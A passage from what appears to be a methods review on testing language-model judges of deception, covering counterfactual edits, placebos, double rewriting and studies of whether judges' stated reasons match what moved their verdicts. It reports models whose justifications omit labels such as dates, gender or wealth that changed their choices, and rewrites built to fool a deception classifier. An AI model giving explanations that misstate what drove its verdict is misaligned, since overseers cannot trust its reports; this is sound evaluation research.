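They also found that reasons written after the label were easier to interpret, because they all supported the same verdict. In one example, a witness claims not to remember something and then describes trying to telephone a man named Hemy. The model's verdict was "deceptive" whether it gave its reasons before or after the label. When it reasoned first, it listed the poor memory, the vague wording and a repeated "I" as suspicious, but added that the timeline could suggest truthfulness. When it gave the label first, it cited only suspicious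 features, including the witness's remark that the call was "a very normal thing for me to have done".

One-sided reasons are easier to count but not necessarily more faithful. A model that has just written "Deceptive" will tend to continue with text that supports that verdict. If the verdict was close, a faithful explanation would also mention the evidence against it.

This could also account for the 16 speakers whom LLaMA called both vague and deceptive. Suppose vagueness had no effect on LLaMA's verdicts, but the model cited it in a tenth of the reasons it wrote after "Deceptive" and in none of those it wrote after "Truthful". Every reason that cited vagueness would then accompany a "deceptive" verdict, as in the data. The fact that LLaMA cited vagueness only for speakers it called deceptive is therefore no evidence that vagueness changed any verdict.

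The accuracy of the verdicts that cite a cue doesn't measure how much the judge uses that cue either. Suppose this imaginary judge is right about 60% of the people it calls deceptive, and picks the cues it mentions at random. Then its verdicts of deception will be right about 60% of the time whether they cite vagueness, hesitation or any other cue.

When LLaMA gave reasons, its accuracy on the courtroom transcripts was at most 66% overall, but 86% in the cases where it cited detail. Miah and colleagues suggest that details are more informative in court than elsewhere. This claim is about cue validity and could be true even if LLaMA didn't base its verdicts on detail. The model might, for example, mention details mostly when the case is clear for other reasons.

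Better counting would remove some of the errors. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which covers loans, university admissions and hiring rather than deception, uses language models to detect whether a response mentions a given factor. To check eight of these detectors, two of the researchers labelled 100 responses on a scale from "clearly verbalized" to "clearly not verbalized". A detector that reads for meaning could recognise "she never says when any of this happened" as a reference to vagueness. In studies of deception, it would also need to record whether the judge called the cue present or absent, so that "no indication of hesitation" isn't counted as the same reason as "frequent hesitation". Even a perfect count would measure only how often judges cite a cue, not whether it affected their verdicts.

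The style of a judge's reasons is no better a guide to what caused the verdict. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) had language models judge deception under different psychological theories and analysed their rationales with LIWC. The theories that produced the most accurate verdicts, such as the verifiability approach, also produced rationales with the most signs of cognitive effort. The paper suggests that signs of effort in a model's language may be linked to its deception judgments. But a model that has to look for checkable details will probably write about checking details, however it arrives at the verdict.

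### Stated reasons as hypotheses

Reasons can still help researchers decide what to test. Asking for them adds only one line to a prompt, anyone can read them, and commercial services provide them even when they don't reveal probabilities. They can also suggest cues that no word list would contain, such as the witness's insistence that the telephone call was normal. A researcher can delete that remark and measure how much the log-odds change. Researchers have to collect new reasons for each judge, though, and the counts from Miah and colleagues and from Velutharambath and colleagues describe models from 2024.

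*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) shows how to test a model's suggestions. The researchers began with words that helped a trained classifier predict whether a review was deceptive. They asked a language model what broader patterns of writing these words might reflect, then checked whether those patterns appeared in the data. The suggested patterns helped separate genuine reviews from deceptive ones, including new reviews of the same kind.

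The suggestions were most useful when the model started from the predictive words, and less useful when it relied on its prior knowledge. This is a reason for caution about prompted judges, because their ideas about liars come mostly from prior knowledge. The tests also concerned cue validity, so researchers would still have to test cue use separately, by experimentally comparing a judge's stated reasons with the measured causes of its verdicts.

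Stated reasons are least helpful for finding cues that a judge never mentions. For example, a judge might label second-language speakers as deceptive because they use simple sentences, but give a different reason. Researchers have to get hypotheses about such cues elsewhere, for instance from psychological theories of lying or from what the people it wrongly judges to be lying have in common.

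## How does changing the text show which cues move a verdict?

When a judge's explanation gives vagueness as the reason for disbelieving a witness, a researcher can add the missing details to her statement and see whether the verdict changes. This kind of rewrite, called a *counterfactual edit*, changes one cue and keeps the rest of the text the same, so any change in the verdict's log-odds should come from that cue. The method requires only the judge's verdicts, so it works on commercial services that hide the model's internals, and on cues that don't appear in the judge's explanations.

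### One statement in four versions

The researcher first chooses a cue and defines exactly what counts as it. Hesitation, for example, could mean filler sounds, restarted sentences or long pauses, and a judge might respond to only one of these. The researcher then writes matched versions of a statement, with and without the cue. Testing two cues together requires four versions, one for each combination, because the effect of one cue may depend on the other. The table shows an invented example in which a witness describes a burglary and a language model judges whether she is lying.

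| Version | Statement | Log-odds | Probability of "deceptive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | I got home at ten past six, put the shopping away and heard glass break next door. | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Hesitation | I, um, I got home at ten past six, put the shopping away and, uh, heard glass break next door. | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Vagueness | I got home in the evening, did a few things and heard a noise from next door. | 0.2 | 0.55 |
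| Both | I, um, I got home in the evening, did a few things and, uh, heard a noise from next door. | 1.4 | 0.80 |

With hesitation added, the specific statement is still judged "truthful" and the vague one "deceptive". But hesitation raises the log-odds of a "deceptive" verdict by 0.4 when the witness is specific (from −1.0 to −0.6) and by 1.2 when she is vague (from 0.2 to 1.4). Vagueness raises them by 1.2 without hesitation and by 2.0 with it, and changes the verdict to "deceptive" in both cases.

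Statisticians call this kind of dependence an *interaction*. If the effects of the two cues simply added up, hesitation and vagueness together would raise the log-odds by 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6, but they raise them by 2.4. No single number therefore describes how much the judge uses hesitation, which adds 0.4 when a statement is not vague and 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2 when it is. A researcher could report the average effect, which is 0.8 if half the statements are vague, but that would understate how much hesitation affected the verdict on a vague witness.

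The researcher next checks length and meaning. The hesitant versions are three words longer than the fluent ones, so the researcher can add three harmless words to the plain version and measure the log-odds again to see whether length matters. Meaning is harder to preserve. The hesitant witness reports the same events as the fluent one, but the vague witness necessarily leaves things out, so the researcher can require only that the vague version not contradict the original.

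In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had people and a language model rewrite statements to fool a deception classifier, and checked the rewrites for both length and meaning. Each rewrite had to stay within 20 words of the original's length, and they discarded 52 of the model's 330 attempts for including a version that was too short. To check meaning, they had 349 raters read a three-sentence summary of the original story and score how realistically a text followed from it. The people's rewrites scored lower than the originals, so the researchers dropped the worst 70. The meaning check is loose, because a rewrite can lose a time of day or gain an "I think" and still fit the summary, and those changes could matter to a judge of deception.

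The researcher also needs a *placebo*, a version that rewords the statement without changing the cue, such as "I came home at ten past six, put away the shopping and heard glass breaking next door." If the placebo also has log-odds of −1.0, the vagueness probably caused the rise of 1.2 in the vague version. If the placebo has log-odds of −0.4, rewording alone explains half of the rise. The effect of the cue is the difference in log-odds between the edited version and the placebo.

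The last step is to run the judge on every version and average over many statements:

effect of a cue = average of (log-odds with the cue − log-odds of the matched text without it)

One run of each version is enough if the judge gives its verdict first and the service shows probabilities, but a judge that reasons first needs several. Counting labels instead of reading probabilities takes far more runs. In the example, hesitation raises the probability of "deceptive" from 0.27 to 0.35 for the specific witness. Counting labels would take roughly 450 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Those runs would all involve one witness, so they could not show that the judge responds to hesitation in other people's statements.

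### Measuring cues without editing them

Writing matched versions is a lot of work. A researcher could instead collect ordinary statements, measure the cues in each, and fit the lens model's regression of verdicts on cues. But cues tend to occur together in real speech, so their separate effects are harder to estimate this way.

Suppose the judge in the example reads 100 statements. The witness is both hesitant and vague in 45 of them, neither in 45, only hesitant in five, and only vague in five. If each statement gets the log-odds from the table, the hesitant ones average 1.20 and the fluent ones −0.88, a difference of 2.08. The true average effect of hesitation is 0.8. The difference overstates it because the hesitant statements are usually vague too.

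A regression that includes both cues does give 0.8, but only because vagueness is on the researcher's list and the program measures it without error. If the program misses some of the vagueness, the estimate for hesitation will include part of vagueness's effect. The estimate also depends heavily on the ten statements that contain one cue without the other. Unless the researcher adds a term for the combination, the regression gives 0.8 for everyone, which hides the difference between 0.4 and 1.2.

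The largest study of this kind concerns judges of answer quality, which choose the better of two answers to a question. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then separately on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. For each judge they fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of preferring answer A = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇

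Each d records which answer the judge found higher on one attribute, each w is that attribute's weight, and b is a constant. The regressions predicted about 82% of the judges' choices. When the researchers fitted each half of the data separately, a judge's two sets of weights agreed closely (reliability between 0.91 and 0.99). But the weights of different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. For instance, Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions more than correctness, and Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy more than correctness.

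The judges agreed much more about the attributes. In a comparison of 19 of them, two judges who preferred different answers still gave the same result on 85.9% of the attributes. If judges of deception behave similarly, two of them could agree that a witness was vague while only one called her a liar. Asking each judge whether the statement is vague would then not show how much vagueness counts in its verdict.

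Cao and colleagues write that their weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation, and that judges may combine attributes in ways that a weighted sum cannot express. The high reliability also doesn't show that the attributes caused the choices. If detailed answers are usually correct in both halves of the data, the regression will fail to separate detail from correctness in the same way in each half. The weights can still help a researcher decide which cues to edit first.

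### Correlations followed by edits

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) is an early study that tried both methods on the same texts. It gave language models a contentious question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with one web page arguing for "yes" and one arguing for "no". The models had to choose an answer based on the two pages, so they were judging evidence rather than whether anyone was being deceptive. The study used models that are now old, namely Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna 1.5, WizardLM 1.2, GPT-4 and Claude Instant 1. A page's *win rate* was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer the page supported, with each pair shown in both orders.

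Wan and colleagues first checked which features of a page correlated with a high win rate. They found no correlation for readability or the number of different words, but a strong one for similarity to the question in every model except GPT-4. They then had Claude Instant edit the pages that argued for "yes". Some edits changed the style by adding scientific references or making the text more confident, technical or objective. Others made the page more relevant to the question, the simplest by adding "The following text is about the question" and the question itself at the top.

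As a placebo, the researchers added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of the page. Compared with this placebo, the relevance edits raised the win rate substantially, while the style edits mostly had no effect or lowered it. This matters for judges of deception because the style edits make text more credible to people. When the researchers asked the models to rate each page's credibility from one to five, the ratings had little relation to the win rates.

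They also checked that the relevance edits had worked by measuring the longest run of words that each page shared with the question. This run averaged 6.9 words on pages with the question at the top, 5.1 after a rewrite for relevance, and only 2.0 to 2.5 after the style edits. The check doesn't show whether the style edits changed the style as intended, or what else they changed. In one example, the "objective" edit shortened three paragraphs about landline telephones to three sentences and dropped the advice to use a landline to verify strange requests. If that page then lost more often, its tone or the missing advice could be why.

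The placebo can't separate these explanations because it only adds three words to the page. It suits the similarly small edit that puts the question at the top. A fair placebo for a complete rewrite would be another complete rewrite by the same model, using a prompt that doesn't mention the cue.

### Rewording alone can change the verdict

Pfründer and colleagues included that kind of placebo in their test of a deception judge. They had fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, on true and invented personal stories, and it classified about 78% of stories correctly. For the test, they used only stories that it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. Llama 3.3 then rewrote each story to make lies look true or truths look like lies. In a separate run, it paraphrased the stories using a prompt that didn't mention deception.

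| Rewrite by Llama 3.3 (first attempt) | Lies: change in confidence | Lies now judged truthful | Truths: change in confidence | Truths now judged deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to reverse the impression | −44.7 points | 53.8% | −0.9 points | 0.0% |
| Told only to paraphrase | −32.0 points | 35.4% | −1.0 points | 0.8% |

On lies, paraphrasing alone therefore lowered the classifier's confidence about 70% as much as the deliberate attempt did. Some of that drop may come from picking stories on which the classifier was unusually confident, since almost any change would tend to lower its confidence. But Pfründer and colleagues picked the truths in the same way, and the classifier's confidence on those barely changed. Rewriting a text with Llama seems to make it look more truthful to this classifier.

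Without the placebo, a researcher could easily misread such a result. Suppose she has Llama add times and places to deceptive statements, and the judge's confidence in "deceptive" falls by 32 points. She might conclude that the judge relies on detail, when a paraphrase with no added detail would have lowered it just as much. She could also miss a cue that the judge does use, because rewording that makes a text look more truthful can cancel the effect of a suspicious cue added in the same rewrite.

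The effect may arise because Llama made the same changes whether it was trying to make a story look true or false. It raised the reality monitoring score, removed words about thinking and used fewer, more complex sentences. When the aim was to make truths look deceptive, it succeeded in only 4.2% of cases after up to ten attempts, while people succeeded in 52.2%. A researcher who asks a language model to "make this witness sound less sure" therefore has to measure whether the edited statement contains more signs of doubt. Human editors may be better at adding such cues, but in this study they also changed the original meaning more.

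These figures come from one fine-tuned classifier, and a prompted judge may respond differently to paraphrase, so each judge needs its own placebo. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) describes a plan for a similar comparison for human judges and two trained classifiers, using original statements, unguided rewrites and guided rewrites. Comparing the two kinds of rewrite separates the effect of the guidance from the effect of having a language model rewrite the statement.

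### An edit rarely changes only one cue

The main objection to counterfactual edits is that changing one feature of a text also changes others. Deleting "um" makes a witness sound more fluent, but it also shortens her statement and perhaps makes her sound better educated. Adding the time of a phone call adds a number, a detail and something that an investigator could check. If the verdict changes, the researcher knows that the edit caused the change but not which part of the edit did.

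Some of these side effects are accidents of the rewriting, and researchers can correct for them. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a correction for reward models, which score the quality of answers so that other models can be trained to write better ones. They rewrite each text twice. For a vague statement, the first rewrite makes it specific and the second makes it vague again. The researcher then ignores the original and compares the two rewrites:

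effect of vagueness = score of (vague again) − score of (made specific)

If the rewriting model always corrects spelling mistakes, for example, both texts have corrected spelling and the correction cancels out.

Reber and colleagues tested this on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o change the openings. One of the reviews with typos scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, because GPT-4o had also fixed the typos. A researcher who compared only these two versions would conclude that the opening vowel had lowered the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6, so the difference between the two rewrites was zero. Across the collection, estimates from comparing originals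 with rewrites got worse as the researchers added more typos, while estimates from comparing two rewrites stayed near zero.

Double rewriting also gave much smaller effects for length on real reward models than a plain comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that the models' well-known preference for long answers may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. The correction costs only about $60 for 25,000 reviews. The second rewrite also tests the first, because reversing the change should restore the original scores if the rewriter changed only the intended feature.

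The proof that the method works relies on two assumptions, and both may fail for judges of deception. One is that a rewrite's accidental changes don't depend on its direction. But making a statement specific requires inventing a time or a place that may be implausible, while making it vague only requires leaving details out.

The other assumption is that the accidental changes don't interact with the cue. In the witness example, they do. If the rewriter always removes hesitation, then making the hesitant, vague version (at 1.4) specific produces the plain version (at −1.0). Making that vague again produces the fluent vague version (at 0.2). The single rewrite gives an effect of vagueness of 1.4 − (−1.0) = 2.4, which wrongly includes the hesitation. The double rewrite gives 0.2 − (−1.0) = 1.2, which is correct for a fluent witness, but for this hesitant witness the effect of vagueness is 2.0.

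Other side effects are inseparable from the cue, so no correction will remove them. An account that gives the exact time of an event, for example, cannot also be vague about when it happened. The researcher can instead edit the same cue in several ways that have different side effects, such as adding a place, a name or the colour of a car. If all these edits lower the log-odds by a similar amount, detail is the likely cause. If only adding the time of day lowers them, the judge may be responding to numbers.

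The choice of which statements to edit also affects the result. Reber and colleagues distinguish the effect of removing a feature from texts that have it from the effect of adding it to texts that don't, and find that the two can differ substantially. To learn whether hesitant witnesses would have been believed if they had spoken fluently, a researcher should remove the hesitation from real hesitant statements. Adding "um" to polished prose instead tests how hesitation would affect the verdict on fluent statements, and the edited text may look odd enough to affect the verdict on its own.

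### Accusations in group conversations

Observational comparisons are even harder to interpret in a game of Mafia or Werewolf, because many more things change together. Kao and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo transcripts of games, and it named at least one of the two mafia players in 58.6% of those played by humans and 52.3% of those played by GPT-4o. They conclude that the language models deceive better than people. But the models' messages averaged 110 words, compared with six for people's, and the models' games had almost four times as many messages. The detector may have had trouble with the amount of text.

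The difference in accuracy is also small. Kao and colleagues cut each game off after successive days and counted each part as a separate transcript, which gave 111 transcripts from 35 model games and 87 from 28 human games. Even if all the transcripts were independent, the difference would be less than one standard error. Shortening the models' messages while keeping their accusations and denials would test whether length matters.

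*WOLF* gives another example of a cue that needs to be tested by editing the text. In its games, language models rated how suspicious they found each other's statements. The werewolves' average rating was 53%, lower than that of the Seer (55%), who secretly learns other players' roles, and the Doctor (61%), who secretly protects someone each night. Both of these roles are on the villagers' side, and the paper explains their ratings by their need to withhold information or hedge. Suspicion of the Seer fell from 57% before the role's findings came out to 49% afterwards.

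The explanation is plausible, but the game was also further along when the Seer spoke up, and the Seer's findings themselves gave the other players a reason to trust the Seer. The numbers are also shaky, since the abstract reports 7,320 statements and the results section reports 324, only 39 of them from Doctors. A researcher could test the explanation by rewriting a Seer's hedged statement as a plain one with the same content and showing both versions to the same judge at the same point in the game.

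Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, came closer to an experiment by measuring a judge's belief just before and after a message. They generated 200 seven-player Werewolf games between language models and found 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or directly called them a wolf. The judges, 40 configurations of openly available models, read the game from a villager's viewpoint and judged who was on the wolves' team, not whether a statement was a lie.

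Before each message, the judge rated both the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). It then saw the message and its earlier ratings, and reported how far each belief had shifted, again from −3 to +3. In a smaller preliminary test, the researchers repeated this with six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the average shifts, with positive numbers meaning more suspicion.

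| Judges | Accuser's real team | Accused, after a voiced suspicion | Accused, after a direct accusation | Accuser, after a direct accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 open configurations | Villagers | 0.49 | 0.98 | −0.51 |
| 40 open configurations | Wolves | 0.30 | 0.74 | −0.34 |
| 6 commercial models | Villagers | 0.34 | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| 6 commercial models | Wolves | −0.10 | −0.13 | 0.50 |

The open models became more suspicious of the accused and less suspicious of the accuser, even when the accuser was a wolf. When they already trusted the accuser, the accuser's real team made almost no difference. Their suspicion of the accused rose by 0.94 after messages from villagers and by 0.96 after messages from wolves. The commercial models handled accusations by wolves much better and became more suspicious of the accuser. But when they trusted the wolf, they too became more suspicious of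 the accused, by an average of 0.81.

Yang and colleagues showed the judge its earlier rating because a judge that rates the players afresh might reconsider the whole game instead of the one message. They point out that seeing the earlier rating may anchor the judge, so that it reports a smaller or larger shift than it otherwise would. They did not compare the two procedures. Where a model's probabilities are available, a researcher could ask it who is a wolf with and without the message and compare the log-odds, which would avoid both the anchor and the self-report. Averaging over repeated runs would reduce the noise from rating the game afresh.

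The design shows what happens when a message arrives, but not which of its words matter. Direct accusations shifted the open models' beliefs about twice as much as voiced suspicions did, but the wording may not be the reason, because these were different messages from different moments. A player who says outright that someone is a wolf may be a Seer who has just checked, or may be speaking late in the game, when the evidence is stronger. To isolate the wording, a researcher would stop the game at one message and write it in two ways, "Dana is a wolf" and "I'm starting to wonder about Dana", with the same reasons after each. A message from the same player that accuses nobody would serve as the placebo. The transcript has to end at the edited message, because later players reply to the original message, and a judge could infer the original accusation from their replies.

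## Do the stated reasons name the cues that moved the verdict?

To test whether a judge's reasons are faithful, a researcher can measure how much each cue changes the verdict, count how often the judge names that cue, and compare the two.

The results below come from eight studies, none of which tested verdicts about deception. In four, judges picked the better of two answers, stories, summaries or recordings. In the other four, models answered questions or classified texts. Among the deception studies, Miah and colleagues counted the cues that judges cited but didn't edit the texts, and Pfründer and colleagues edited texts for a classifier that doesn't write reasons. The methods would work on a judge of deception, but the numbers might be quite different.

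### Labels that change the choice

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two texts. The texts were 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a collection for testing judges of creative writing. After each pair they added two invented labels, for instance that one answer was written in 2025 and the other in 1950. They then swapped the labels and kept everything else the same.

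The *verdict shift rate* is the share of choices that change when the labels swap. The *cue acknowledgement rate* is the share of the judge's justifications that mention the label as a reason. In practice, the researchers compute the first as a difference:

verdict shift rate = share of first answers chosen with label A − share of first answers chosen with label B

where the second answer always carries the other label. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs when it had the 2025 label and in 42% when it had the 1950 label, a shift of 30 points. Opposite changes cancel out in this calculation. If 35 choices had followed the newer label and five the older one, the result would still be 30, so the true share of changed choices may be higher.

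The date shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 points on stories, and Gemini's by 16 points on answers and 4 points on stories. Author labels also shifted choices. GPT-4o favoured answers attributed to an expert over those from an unknown source by 18 points, and Gemini favoured stories attributed to a human over those attributed to a language model by 22 points. Neither model mentioned a label in any of its justifications.

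A faithful judge would mention the date whenever it settled the choice. It settled GPT-4o's choice in at least 30 of the 100 ELI5 pairs, so at least 30% of the justifications for those 100 pairs should have mentioned it. The prompt may explain some of the omissions, because it asked for the choice first and then for "a brief explanation of why this response is better". A recent date hardly makes a short story better, so a model that took the question literally would leave it out. Asking why a statement is deceptive has the same flaw, since it invites the judge to argue against the witness instead of reporting what influenced the verdict.

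In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with six judges from 2024 and 2025. They added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the results for two of the labels on stories, with shifts in percentage points.

| Judge | Shift towards "2025" | Mentions the date | Shift towards "educated" | Mentions education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
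| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Every judge mentioned these labels far less often than the labels changed its choice. On the factual answers in ELI5, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its justifications and Qwen in 57%, and their choices shifted by 37 and 32 points. On stories, both judges' choices shifted nearly as much, but they hardly ever mentioned the date. How often a judge names a cue therefore depends on what it is reading, so a check on hotel reviews would not show how a judge of deception explains its verdicts on courtroom testimony.

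The opposite mismatch also occurred on ELI5, where Qwen mentioned the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its justifications and Gemma in 25%, although swapping the ethnicity labels shifted Qwen's choices by only 3 points and Gemma's by 0. The models may have cited the label as an influence when it wasn't one, or mentioned it only to dismiss it. The label may also have changed many choices in both directions, with the changes cancelling out. The averages can't distinguish these cases or show whether Qwen mentioned the date in the same pairs where the date changed its choice.

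### Verdicts and reasons under false labels

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, start from a requirement they call *cue invariance*. If a label has no bearing on the question, changing it should leave the verdict alone:

P(verdict | texts, label) = P(verdict | texts)

The property of the reasons that the researcher measures should also stay the same on average. Cue invariance is necessary for the reasons to be faithful in this setting, but it isn't sufficient, because a judge could ignore the labels and still misreport which parts of the text mattered.

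The judges were five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which compared two summaries of a document. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. The judges saw them in five conditions:

- without labels
- with labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older program
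- with those labels swapped
- with a credible but uninformative badge
- with swapped labels, followed by a correction

The result was clearest in the last condition, where the judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts after being told that the labels had been the wrong way round, even though the summaries were the same.

Other results from the study are harder to interpret. Tapwal and colleagues measure the pull of a label with a ratio:

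label anchoring = increase in choices the label favours / (that increase + increase in opposite choices + increase in ties)

with any decrease counted as zero. The ratio doesn't reflect the size of the effect. A judge that moved from 50% to 51% in the label's favour would score 1.00, as would one that moved from 50% to 100%. The judges scored 1.00 with the original labels and about 0 with the swapped ones, which is hard to explain if they were simply following the labels.

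To study the reasons separately, the researchers measured how much the explanation changed in cases where swapping the labels had not changed the verdict. They calculated this drift as (1 − cosine) / 2, where the cosine compares the two explanations' embeddings and runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. They report a drift of 0.75 to 0.81, which implies cosines between −0.50 and −0.62. Two explanations of the same choice between the same summaries should be much more alike than that, so the figures may not come from the stated formula. The researchers also scored whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. Mistral's explanations scored highest, at about 0.43, but by the stated definition any score below 0.5 means that more explanations leaned towards the other label. The study gives no confidence intervals,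 and its evidence that the reasons followed the labels is much weaker than its evidence that the verdicts did.

One experiment is closer to deception research because it changed how confident a text sounded. When the researchers rewrote a summary in a more assertive tone without altering its facts, the judges' choices shifted towards the rewritten version by 4 to 11 points. The shift was slightly larger, at 8 to 14 points, when the researchers asked the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first.

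A stricter procedure, which Tapwal and colleagues call Proof-Before-Preference, reduced it to between 0 and 2 points. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts. It then scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can no longer change, and adds up the scores. But under this procedure the judges also called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs a tie, which left few choices that could shift. A tie was the right answer for paraphrases. The equivalent for a judge of deception would be a third verdict, "cannot tell", which may also be the right answer for many statements.

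### Broad terms in place of the cue

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that judge the quality of recorded speech, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five of them can compare two recordings and give reasons. When the only difference between two clips was that one was 6 decibels louder, these five chose the louder clip 57.8% of the time on average, counting a tie as half. Individual judges ranged from 54.1% to 61.6%. Human listeners also preferred the louder clip, though its speech was no better.

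The preference gives a rough idea of how often a faithful judge would mention the volume. Suppose that a share q of the choices went to the louder clip because it was louder, and the rest split evenly. Then

preference = q + (1 − q) / 2, so q = 2 × preference − 1

For preferences of 54.1% and 61.6%, q is 8% and 23%. A judge in this range should mention volume in at least 8% to 23% of its reasons. But Huo and colleagues found no direct terms for loudness, such as "loud" or "quiet", in the reasons from UniSRM, one of the five judges.

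Silence had a much larger effect on UniSRM. When the researchers added a second of silence to both ends of a clip, the model preferred the padded clip to the original only 6.9% of the time, so by the same reasoning silence decided about 86% of the choices. Yet words for silence appeared in at most a few per cent of the judges' reasons. Four of the judges mentioned repetition more often, in 5.7% to 27.9% of their reasons when a clip contained the same speech twice.

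Whatever the researchers changed, the reasons mostly used the same broad terms, such as naturalness, clarity and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). Huo and colleagues call such reasons underspecified but don't claim they are unfaithful. "Prosody" could refer to a pause, for example, which a count of preset words would miss.

Judges of deception can use similar terms. A judge that calls a witness "evasive" may be responding to her pauses, to a time missing from her account or to a change of subject. Testing each cue would require a different edit. A researcher can ask the judge to quote the words that made her seem evasive and then edit those words.

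### Correlating effects with citations

Swapping a label tests one cue at a time. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compare all the important parts of a question at once. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job and preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders but left their ages and skills alone, it still preferred the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

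They call the parts of a question *concepts*, and a concept's *causal effect* is the change in the model's answers when an edit changes that concept:

CE = average over edits of D(answers to the edited question ‖ answers to the original)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over answers of P × ln(P / Q)

For the invented burglary witness, making her vague raised the probability of "deceptive" from 0.27 to 0.55, which gives

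D = 0.55 × ln(0.55 / 0.27) + 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.73) ≈ 0.17

Adding hesitation raised the probability only to 0.35, a divergence of about 0.02. The first effect is roughly ten times as large as the second in divergence but only three times as large in log-odds (1.2 against 0.4), because divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change.

The *explanation-implied effect*, or EE, is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer, averaged over the original and edited questions. *Causal concept faithfulness* is the correlation between the two across the concepts in a question:

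faithfulness = correlation(CE, EE)

The correlation between citation rates and causal effects is 1 if they rise together in a straight line, and negative if the model mostly cites the concepts that affect its verdicts least.

The researchers used GPT-4o to list the concepts, write the edited questions and label which concepts each explanation cited. They collected 50 responses to each version of a question. Because a question contains only a few concepts, they fitted a statistical model that shares information between questions. They applied the method to 30 ambiguous questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 questions from medical licensing exams. The table gives the results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

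| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, has the highest scores, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the three with confidence.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had a causal effect of 0.03, and never cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. A third concept, the event they had signed up for, had an effect of 0.03 and was never cited. Across these three concepts, the plain correlation between causal effect and how often the explanations cited the concept is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report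 −0.34 because their statistical model pulls each question's score towards the others.

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid choosing when a question mentions social groups, in which case the omission did not simply hide a prejudice. A judge of deception could likewise answer "truthful" because accusing someone seems harmful, then cite the story's consistency as its reason.

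On a medical question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07 on its answer, but never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept (0.32). Mental state is ordinary medical evidence, so there was no obvious reason to hide its influence.

### A worked example with four cues

A simplified version of this test would suit a judge of deception. The researcher edits one cue at a time in many statements, averages the change in log-odds, and records how often the judge cites each cue. The table gives invented results for four cues.

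| Cue | Average effect on log-odds | Citation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | 1.6 | 20% |
| Vagueness | 0.8 | 70% |
| Implausibility | 0.1 | 60% |
| Few references to oneself | 0.0 | 5% |

The average effect is 0.625 and the average citation rate is 38.75. Multiplying each cue's two deviations from these averages and adding up the products gives

(0.975 × −18.75) + (0.175 × 31.25) + (−0.525 × 21.25) + (−0.625 × −33.75) = −2.875

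Dividing by the square root of the two sums of squared deviations gives the correlation:

−2.875 / √(1.6475 × 2918.75) ≈ −0.04

The citation rates therefore have almost no linear relation to the measured effects. The judge correctly leaves out self-references and often cites vagueness, which has some effect on its verdicts. But it also often cites implausibility, which has little effect, and seldom cites hesitation, which has the largest effect.

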